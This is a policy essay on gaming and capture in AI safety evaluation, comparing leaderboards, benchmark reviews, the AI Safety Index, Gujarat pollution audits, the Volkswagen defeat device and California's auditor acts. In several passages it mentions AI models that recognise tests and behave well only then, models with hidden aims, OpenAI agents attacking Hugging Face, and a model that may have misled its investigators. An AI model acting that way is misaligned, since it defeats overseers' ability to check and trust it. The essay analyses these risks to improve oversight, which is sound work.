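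LMArena added that the advantage disappears as new users vote. If the winning copy gained 20 points by luck in its first 3,000 votes, the advantage would fall, on average, to 10 points after 6,000 total votes and to 2 points after 30,000. But a developer gets most of its publicity on the day of release, before most of those votes arrive.

The company's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates luck from real differences between versions and argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable if the goal is users' approval, but less reassuring if approval is a proxy for something else, because the version that wins the most votes may be the one that flatters users best. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

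Private testing can also give developers training data, because a developer that runs its own model for the ranking sees every question users send to it. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, replacing 70% of a model's training examples with Arena data raised its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this benchmark has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't establish a gain on the real ranking.

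Arena has adopted some of the researchers' recommendations. It publishes a list of retired models, and it now typically gives every public model a similar chance of appearing in a contest, whereas the policy of LMArena (2025) favoured high-scoring models. Arena also labels a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the model's release (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). But developers can still test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. The researchers had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit, such as three versions at a time.

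### What 210 benchmarks leave out

A developer that reports every attempt can still be reporting on the wrong thing. In their January 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues counted several common faults:

- 81% test only for risks that researchers already know well.
- 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail results.
- 89% use a fixed set of test data.
- 68% test single exchanges rather than longer conversations.

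Only 34% of the 210 benchmarks specify which risks they cover, and just two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. The reviewers classified the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative. Fixed data and familiar risks make testing cheap and results easy to compare, but developers also know exactly what to train for.

The review makes ten recommendations. One is to adjust test results for how often people make each kind of request. The calculation multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real requests that are of that kind. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, this gives:

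| Kind of request | Refused in tests | Share of real requests | Not refused, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The paper's results for the last two rows don't match its formula. They put violence at about 11,500 and sexual content at about 1,200, which reverses their order. Even the corrected figures don't account for severity, and 11 answers that encourage self-harm could do more damage than thousands of sexual ones. Another recommendation is therefore to base severity ratings on established research or standards.

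Yu and colleagues also built a trial benchmark on conversations with American teenagers about mental health. They estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol in cases involving suicide attempts was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. The difference arose because far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude; both models gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of cases. The estimate could help a health agency decide where to act first, but publishing it as a score would largely penalise a developer for having more users.

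The reviewers also recommend that benchmark designers state what a benchmark leaves out, search for new kinds of failure, report uncertainty, and check results against real use. They want designers to record the exact version of every model and prompt, and to keep revising their tests with help from the people who may be harmed.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies rather than individual models. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts in AI research and governance volunteered to review evidence collected up to 3 June. They graded each company in six areas, and each expert decided how to weigh the evidence. The institute published the average grades but kept each expert's grades confidential.

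Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

Most of the evidence concerns companies' policies, governance and disclosure. Only four of the 37 indicators are benchmark scores, while others cover incidents, military use and technical safeguards such as watermarks. If the six areas had equal weight, and the indicators within each area did too, the four benchmarks would make up about 7% of the overall grade. Answering the institute's own survey and endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence would each count for 1.7%. The true weights may differ because each reviewer chose their own.

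A company could therefore improve its grade considerably without changing any of its models. For example, xAI scored 0.65 overall and received a D for information sharing. If it raised that D to Anthropic's B+, its overall score would rise to about 1.03, again assuming equal weights. Its overall grade would rise from F to D, and it would move ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The Future of Life Institute encourages such changes and lists ways companies can improve future scores "with relatively modest effort". For several companies, the first item is to publish a full safety framework.

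Published commitments still have some value because they let outsiders notice when a company breaks or weakens them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the panel's criticism of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for retreating from earlier commitments to pause development. In some cases, reviewers also examined how companies behaved. They considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The institute itself calls stated commitments an unreliable proxy for safety practice.

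Developers have grounds to object to the grades. A company can't tell how much a particular weakness lowered its grade when the weights and individual grades are secret. It might also argue that endorsing a public statement is a political position rather than a safety measure, or that the panel includes people who campaign for AI regulation. Secrecy lets reviewers criticise powerful companies more freely, but the institute could publish anonymous grades and weights without taking away that freedom.

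Companies also dispute some of the evidence. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud deny American allegations of military ties. The panel criticised Anthropic over a reported link to an air strike on a school. According to the Future of Life Institute, chief executive Dario Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the company's system, but maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision.

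The grades also go out of date quickly. They were given before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face later that summer, and OpenAI was one of three companies with the highest grade for risk assessment. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

### Making scores harder to game

Hiding a test's questions prevents a developer from training on them, but the questions may not stay hidden. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can record the questions during the first test and train on them before the second. The tester can avoid this by running the model itself or by using each question only once. Secrecy also makes the tester's work harder to check. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on private evaluators who conceal some or all of their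 methods. An independent reviewer with access to the questions could look for errors and favouritism while keeping the questions secret.

Even when a benchmark's questions are hidden, a developer can test twenty versions of a system and publish only the highest score. If each version would pass 90% of all possible questions, the best of the twenty will score about 92.5% on average on a 500-question test, purely by luck. Requiring the developer to retest that version on 500 new questions brings its expected score back to 90%, provided the developer can't repeat the retest and pick the 'best' result.

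Registration makes that rule enforceable. Before testing, the developer tells the tester which version it will submit, which benchmark it will use and how many attempts it will make. The tester then publishes every result, including those for versions the developer abandons. Publishing every result may discourage some useful experiments, so developers could keep early trials private if they used separate questions and published no scores from them. An outside tester would have to control access to the final test, because a developer that runs the test itself can leave out a failed attempt.

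Rotating the questions limits the value of training on old ones, but it makes scores harder to compare over time. To compare them, testers can run an older model on the new questions. If last year's model scored 90% on the old set and scores 82% on the new one, then this year's model, with 88% on the new set, has improved by 6 points rather than declined by 2. Rotation matters most when developers can learn the questions, and disclosing every attempt is most important if scores are noisy and developers can easily produce many versions.

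These measures protect a score from selective reporting and memorisation, but they can't make it measure safety. A new set of questions may track capability as closely as the old one, and a model that recognises tests may behave well even on questions it has never seen. An unannounced check on whether a company follows its published policies is the scorecard equivalent of a hidden question. The Future of Life Institute could publish its scoring weights in advance and weight the results of such checks more heavily, but companies would have to give someone access to carry them out.

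## Pollution audits in Gujarat and the diesel emissions test

Access to a company helps an auditor only if the auditor reports honestly and the company can't prepare for the check. Hardly anyone can say how often audits of certified AI models meet those conditions, because a model's true safety is so hard to establish afterwards. In the Indian state of Gujarat, however, researchers re-measured factory pollution that auditors had already reported, and in the United States and Europe they measured the on-road emissions of car models that had passed a laboratory test.

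### Auditors who depend on the plants they audit

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring plants with high pollution potential to have an outside environmental audit every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the system. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the chimney, and reported to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict, since an audit team could take at most 15 plants a year and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

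A plant could replace an auditor who reported bad news. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

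- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

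Towards the end, the engineers also visited a sample of plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and measured pollution in both groups.

The legal limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of that limit and only 7% above it. In the back-checks, 19% measured in that range and 59% above the limit.

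The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit but the engineers' back-checks didn't, which suggests false reporting. If plants had spent just enough on filters to comply, or a regulator friendly to industry had set the limit where most plants already were, the back-checks would have clustered too. The engineers also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had. An auditor who only wanted to protect dirty clients would have reported a clean chimney accurately, so it seems that many auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring anything.

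The new system made the reports much more accurate:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors put within the limit, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The last row compares the auditors' readings with the engineers' back-checks. In the old system, auditors reported about 85% of all readings as within the limit, while the engineers found 56% within it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

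### Cleaner plants, but mainly the dirtiest ones

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution again in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, reports a 28% fall. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 figure also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had evidence that those readings were genuine.

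The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because of how the regulator enforced the limit. When its inspectors found pollution at less than one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. An honest report therefore carried little risk for a plant slightly over the limit. An accurate audit of an AI developer would similarly change little if no customer, insurer or regulator acted on it.

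Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions and that the effect could fade over a longer period if the engineers who did the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### What the experiment can separate

The researchers randomised the four-part package as a whole because they had too few plants to test each part separately. The experiment therefore shows that the parts together improved reporting, but not how much each contributed or whether a cheaper combination would have worked.

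In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from recruiting more honest firms. Extra income can't explain it either, because a firm could have spent the money on better work for all its clients. In the smaller sample that had back-checks, the same-firm difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

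When the bonus began at the new year, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, which suggests that the bonus had an effect. But the researchers did not randomise when the bonus started, so anything else that changed for those plants at the new year could also explain the jump.

The bonus probably wasn't the only reason auditors reported more honestly. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travel, sampling and laboratory work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per audit. An auditor who invented the readings saved this money and lost at most 17,500 rupees in bonus. By the logic of random audits, auditors must have feared a further loss, such as exclusion from the scheme or the profession. Treated auditors also reported higher pollution in the first year, before the bonus was introduced.

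The parts also support each other in theory. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no back-checks can keep the money and still invent the readings. If plants choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when engineers check some of their work. An auditor who is assigned by the state but paid the old market price can't afford to measure properly.

### The reform that Gujarat adopted

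Gujarat began randomly assigning auditors and paying them fixed fees across the state in January 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the new guidelines also required auditors' work to be double-checked. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the board still had no on-site back-checks four years later. Board officials reviewed the audit reports instead. They gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have contributed.

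So the state was running a version of the reform that the experiment had never tested. Auditors had less reason to please the plants, but without back-checks they could still profit by inventing readings, and the board had no measure of accuracy to base bonuses on. Other schemes that assign auditors, including California's proposal for AI, could have the same problem.

Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied Gujarat's model but kept their own rules. Neither had an existing system of outside auditors to reform. In August 2025 the national government issued its own audit rules. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that they provide for assigning auditors at random. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

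### A car that recognised its test

The Gujarat reform left one weakness in place. Plants in both groups knew when the auditor was coming, so they could switch on their pollution controls or run the boiler more gently that day. Volkswagen's diesel cars lowered their emissions automatically when they were being tested.

Every car model sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it meets emission limits. In the main test, a technician runs the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. Instruments measure pollutants in the exhaust, including nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and asthma. The fixed pattern makes different cars comparable, but it also makes the test easy to recognise. The rollers do too, because the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still.

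Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used signs like these to detect the test. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory's measurements were accurate, so repeating them would not have revealed the problem.

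Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* credits the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, with first noticing that the emissions of Volkswagen's diesel cars on the road did not match their laboratory results. The ICCT had commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to drive diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Regulators in California and at the EPA then investigated. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators made clear they would not certify its next diesel models without an explanation.

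Electronic Design reported that about 482,000 affected cars had been sold in the United States since 2008. Volkswagen soon acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2016 it agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mainly to buy back cars and reduce pollution, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a further $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. The penalties were severe, but the certificates had already given buyers and regulators false assurance for about seven years.

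The EPA responded by making its tests less predictable. The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reports that within a week of accusing Volkswagen, the agency told all carmakers it would add tests designed to find such software. Less than six weeks later, the EPA accused the company of using a similar device in larger engines. According to ScienceBlog's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Additional Clean Air Act Violations* (2015), these engines emitted up to nine times the permitted amount.

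Europe added a road test for nitrogen oxides in 2017. Regulators initially let new models emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly to allow for measurement errors in the portable equipment and partly to give carmakers time to adapt.

### The gap that needed no cheating

Test results can diverge from real-world performance even if no one breaks the law. Since 2009 the European Union has set carmakers targets for the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars, and it uses laboratory results to check whether they meet them. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a report for the ICCT, compares those results with emissions on the road. It finds that real emissions were 4% above the official figure for cars first registered in 2001 and about 37% above it for those registered in 2016.

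Some gap is unavoidable, because people drive faster than the test requires and use air conditioning. But that gap should stay about the same unless driving habits change a lot, so its growth suggests that carmakers were improving their test results more than their cars. The old procedure allowed them to do this lawfully, for example by choosing favourable test conditions.

A growing gap of this kind can cancel most of the reduction in emissions that a regulator thinks it has achieved. If a car model's official emissions fall by 25%, from 160 to 120 grams per kilometre, while the gap grows from 4% to 37%, its emissions on the road fall by just over 1%, from about 166 grams to 164.

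In 2017 the EU began to introduce a more realistic laboratory test, which greatly reduced the gap between official and real-world fuel use. ICCT figures for cars registered in Germany in 2018, when models approved under both tests were on sale, show a gap of 33% for the old test and 8% for the new one. The gap then started to grow again. Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry meters that record how much fuel they use. Data from about 8 million cars show a gap of 18% for those registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 8%, which came from drivers who chose to log their fuel use online. Drivers' logs for 2021 to 2023 show a smaller gap, about 11% to 12%, but it was also rising.

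The new test is far less accurate for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel. Those registered in 2023 emitted about five times the official amount, mainly because the test assumes that people drive on electricity much more than they do. Suppose a hybrid emits 150 grams per kilometre when its engine runs, and the test assumes that it covers 85% of its distance on electricity. Its official figure is 22.5 grams. If its owner drives only 25% of the distance on electricity, the true figure is 112.5 grams, five times as much, even though the laboratory measured the engine's emissions correctly. electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) mentions carmakers' claims that people are driving more in electric mode, but the gap between official and actual emissions grew between 2021 and 2023.

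The consequences for the climate targets are serious. Excluding zero-emission cars, new cars' average official emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that their emissions on the road fell by 1%.

The meters also allow a correction that the EU is considering, which would tighten a carmaker's target if its gap grew. For example, if the target were 90 grams and the gap rose from 18% to 30%, a proportional correction would lower the target to about 82 grams. The carmaker would then gain nothing from improvements that appeared only in the laboratory. The EU plans to decide whether such a correction is feasible for 2030 onwards, but Díaz and colleagues think the data could support one as early as 2027.

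### Telling a captured auditor from a predictable test

Gujarat's auditors had accurate instruments but also an incentive not to use them. The American laboratories used their instruments honestly, but the cars behaved differently during the test than on the road. In both cases the reports understated pollution, so a regulator who sees only the report and a bad result in real use may not know whether to fix the tester's incentives or the test.

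Suppose an auditor reports 140 milligrams at a plant with a limit of 150, and engineers who arrive unannounced find 400. The regulator could try to explain the difference with a third measurement, sending the same engineers back after telling the plant the date. If they find about 400 again, the auditor's figure was probably false. If they find about 140, the plant probably cleaned up for the auditor's visit.

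In Gujarat, engineers did the back-checks unannounced, so some of the difference between their readings and the auditors' may come from plants preparing for the auditors' visits. But preparation can't explain most of the difference. Plants in the new system also knew when the auditor was coming, and they had more reason to prepare because the auditor was more likely to report accurately, yet their audit reports were much closer to the back-checks.

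The principal has to change who chooses, pays and checks a captured auditor, but that won't fix a predictable test, which requires changing what the auditor measures, or when and where. If the state had picked Volkswagen's testers by lottery and paid them from a central fund, they would have run the same laboratory test and passed the same cars. A surprise road test would have been no better if the carmaker could hire someone who made up the results. An AI developer could likewise pass an audit because it picked a lenient auditor or because its model recognised the tests, and assigning auditors at random would help only with the first problem.

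### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Pollution is unusually easy to check. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and take another sample with standard equipment. Readings vary from day to day, but the variation averages out over many plants. Some claims by AI developers are almost as easy to check, such as how often a particular version of a model refuses requests from a fixed set. A regulator could copy the Gujarat system fairly closely for these claims.

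When auditors check for a property such as the absence of hidden aims, a second auditor may miss the same problems as the first. Bonuses for matching the back-check would then reward shared mistakes, as peer prediction can.

Records of how people use a model are the nearest equivalent to a car's fuel meter. They cover ordinary use, so a model can't do well on them by recognising a test. They are harder to interpret than a fuel reading, because someone has to read them and judge whether an answer was a lie, and a rare failure may not appear in them for years.

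Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, so investigators could find evidence of intent and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. A model can learn to recognise tests without its developer wanting it to, as OpenAI's o3 did. This is closer to the lawful drift in fuel figures than to Volkswagen's deception, and the threat of prosecution for fraud would give a developer little reason to check whether a model had learned to do it.

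## California's plan to verify the verifiers

California has begun to regulate the people who audit AI systems. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state recognise auditors who have shown that they can assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which sets rules for anyone who sells a certain kind of AI audit.

Under SB 813, an auditor can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to become an independent verification organisation, or IVO. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the act and its earlier drafts, lists what the agency must consider, including the applicant's technical staff, its conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses. The applicant also proposes the benchmarks and methods it will use, so IVOs will largely choose their own proxies for safety. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an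 IVO, for example for misrepresenting something in an audit report.

AB 1405 applies to more auditors. From 1 January 2029 no one may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the agency. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor has to follow several independence rules:

- It can accept a reasonable fee, but it can't have any other interest in the developer that would probably impair its objectivity.
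- It can't evaluate controls that it designed or operated for the developer.
- It can't assign anyone to the audit who had a major role in the audited work as the developer's employee in the previous 12 months.
- People working on the audit can't seek a job with the developer until it is over.

An earlier draft of the last rule also barred auditors from joining the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final version does not, so an auditor can write a lenient report and then immediately apply for a job with the developer. Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

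Every audit report must describe the audit's limitations, including gaps in the auditor's access. But the auditor gives the report to the developer, and neither act requires anyone to publish it or send it to the state. Each year, IVOs must report to the agency and the legislature on matters such as their methods and funding, but not on their findings. The agency can investigate a registered auditor after a complaint. Neither act requires anyone to repeat an auditor's measurements, the part of the Gujarat experiment that Gujarat left out of its reform.

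The acts gave the agency until the start of 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs and until the start of 2029 to open the register. Newsom moved those deadlines to 1 May and 1 December 2027 in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September. He also asked experts whether the largest developers should have to host IVOs in their offices. A Virginia act on the same subject took effect in July, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026), although the order describes California's IVO framework as the first in the nation.

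### What a developer gains from an audit

Neither act requires developers to undergo an audit. The legal reward for choosing an audit comes from a single sentence in SB 813. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of that system under a standard identified through the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

A court can therefore take the audit into account but doesn't have to rule for the developer because of it. In a summary published by Mondaq, a law firm says the exact meaning is unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The firm also advises investors to ask whether an AI company has been audited, so an audit might help a developer raise money too.

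A developer could rely on the sentence whether its auditor found ten serious faults or none, because the sentence concerns only the fact that an audit took place. But the court might also look at the findings, and a list of ignored warnings could do the developer a lot of damage. A developer that worries about lawsuits may therefore be safest with an audit that meets the standard but is unlikely to find much.

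Earlier versions of the bill offered developers far more. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a draft that gave developers civil immunity if a private body had certified their model. The next version replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Legislators later removed the presumption too.

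This made audits, including lenient ones, less valuable to developers. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit. A certificate granting complete immunity would be worth $10 million to the developer, even if its model was dangerous. An audit that only reduces the chance of losing to 8% would be worth $2 million. The developer would then have less reason to look for a lenient auditor, but also less reason to hire a good one.

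### Checking the procedures or checking the model

The acts define a covered AI audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a developer needs to comply with state law, not as a test of whether a model is safe. Two definitions in earlier drafts of SB 813 were dropped. One described the audit as an assessment of whether the model itself met the minimum safety, reliability or security requirements in state law. The other would also have covered assessments under an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

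Suppose a developer's procedure is to test each new model for willingness to help with biological weapons, show the results to a safety committee, and release the model only if it refuses at least 99% of the requests. An auditor can use the test logs, the committee's minutes and the release date to check whether the developer followed this procedure. If it did, the developer passes, even if the model refused only because it recognised the test.

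Auditing whether developers follow procedures is still useful, because companies in a hurry skip them. If a procedure catches 60% of dangerous models when followed, and developers follow it half the time, it catches 30% overall. Audits that led developers to follow it every time would raise that to 60%, but catching more would require a better procedure.

Developers also write many of these procedures themselves. SB 53, a California law from 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but largely lets them choose what to promise. Rewarding developers for keeping their promises may lead them to promise less, because a developer that promises thirty demanding checks has more ways to fail an audit than one that promises ten easy ones.

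The state could at least check an audit of procedures by having a second auditor read the same logs. SB 813 sets out who is qualified to assess whether a model is dangerous, but does not require developers to get one of these assessments.

### The software industry's objections

BSA, a trade group whose members include Adobe and Asana, opposed SB 813 in August 2026. It considered a separate California system premature and wanted the state to build on national and international standards. Separate state systems could be expensive for developers. If ten states each required a $500,000 audit, a developer would spend $5 million having much the same work checked.

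The act partly addresses this objection. The agency must align its criteria with existing standards where practicable, and accept earlier audits that satisfy its requirements. The summary on Mondaq lists ISO 42001 and SOC 2 as examples of frameworks whose audits a company might reuse. These frameworks mainly concern how an organisation manages AI and protects data. Reusing such audits would save money, but would also make it easier for a developer to earn legal credit without anyone examining its models.

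BSA also objected that the bill gave undefined "identified standards" a role in lawsuits, which could make voluntary audits an expectation in practice. That could well happen, because once most developers have audits, an injured person's lawyer will ask why the defendant doesn't. The act does not make a developer liable merely for failing to meet a standard, but a jury might still hold the lack of an audit against it. This pressure would give developers a good reason to fix dangerous models if auditors could identify them, but otherwise the audits would be an expensive formality.

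### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensing private organisations to oversee AI is older than the California acts. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). In their scheme, the government sets target outcomes, such as an accident rate below some limit, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. Competition gives the regulators a reason to find cheaper and better methods, which a government department might be slow to do.

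Private regulators could also compete by being lenient, so Clark and Hadfield want the government to check that each one achieves the required outcomes and to withdraw its licence if it doesn't. Under SB 813, the state would also approve private verifiers, but it wouldn't set outcomes they must achieve or require AI developers to buy their services.

*Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, studies how a government should pay such regulators. In its model, companies and regulators try different strategies and tend to copy those that earn the most. "Bounty incentives" reward a regulator only for catching unsafe behaviour. "Vigilant incentives" reward a regulator unless the government discovers that it missed unsafe behaviour. Bova and colleagues recommend vigilant incentives because they expect companies to adjust their behaviour to how closely their regulator checks them.

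A simplified example shows why that matters. Suppose a careful inspection costs a regulator $200,000 and a cursory one costs $50,000. Developers behave safely when their regulator is careful. When it is cursory they cut corners, and it catches them only 30% of the time. The government offers either a $1 million bounty for each catch or a $500,000 fee, which it withholds if it discovers a miss. It discovers half of all misses. The regulator's average profit is:

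| Payment | Careful regulator | Cursory regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −$200,000 | $250,000 |
| Vigilant fee | $300,000 | $275,000 |

Bounties let cursory regulators profit from the bad behaviour they encourage, while careful regulators never earn them because their clients have nothing to hide.

The vigilant fee favours careful work here only if the government discovers at least 43% of the misses. With a $1 million fee, 21% would be enough. But the government may never discover some misses, such as a hidden aim that the model doesn't act on for years. It could get around this by planting flaws in some models.

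SB 813 uses neither kind of payment. A developer can pay an IVO the market rate, but the IVO can't accept payment that depends on the results of its assessment. This rule prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a favorable report and, read literally, may also prevent the state from offering a bounty for an unfavorable one.

The rule can't prevent an auditor from worrying about next year's contract, even if nothing in the current one depends on the audit's result. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. If a critical report makes the developer 30 percentage points more likely to leave, the auditor's expected loss is 0.3 × $1 million = $300,000, or a year and a half of profit.

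### Dependence without a fee

Some evidence suggests that evaluators feel this kind of pressure. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her that they have to be careful because they want companies "to let us back in". She wonders what they avoid saying. Neither account identifies a finding that an evaluator softened or left out.

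METR's policy is not to accept payment from AI developers for its evaluations, so fees can't be the only source of the pressure. It still needs developers to give it access to their models, and it accepts free use of them. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigation of OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. That would be a large sum for a nonprofit to spend on one incident.

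The investigators mainly used the credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the agents' messages. A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them. OpenAI was the subject of the investigation and also supplied its main tool and its computing budget. The conclusions may still be right, but a developer that disliked them could decline to pay for the computing next time.

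Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The money could cover computing as well as salaries. The fund wouldn't give evaluators access to unreleased models, so a developer could still punish a critical evaluator by not inviting it back.

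In a September 2026 letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked developers to admit several groups of evaluators, give them all the same access as the company's own safety staff, and leave them full control over what they write. If several groups have the same access, a group that leaves out an embarrassing finding risks another group publishing it.

The European Union has reduced the dependence differently. In June 2026 it established a panel of 60 independent experts under its AI Act. The panel can issue an alert about a dangerous model, which allows the European Commission to use its investigative powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. These experts don't need a developer's goodwill to start an inquiry, though The Next Web notes that the arrangement doesn't settle who pays for the computing.

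### OpenAI's terms for four assessors

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI named the four organisations that would take part in the first phase. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for matters such as disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, but the terms differ between assessors:

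| Assessor | Task | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal activity during training to find and correct faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
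| Transluce | Find out what OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Six weeks; no fee; OpenAI covers the computing |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the agreements. Transluce's staff can read the models' unedited reasoning and the transcripts of many earlier tests, which outsiders rarely see. But OpenAI has to approve each member of the team, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public wouldn't learn of a fault found only in one of those models. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

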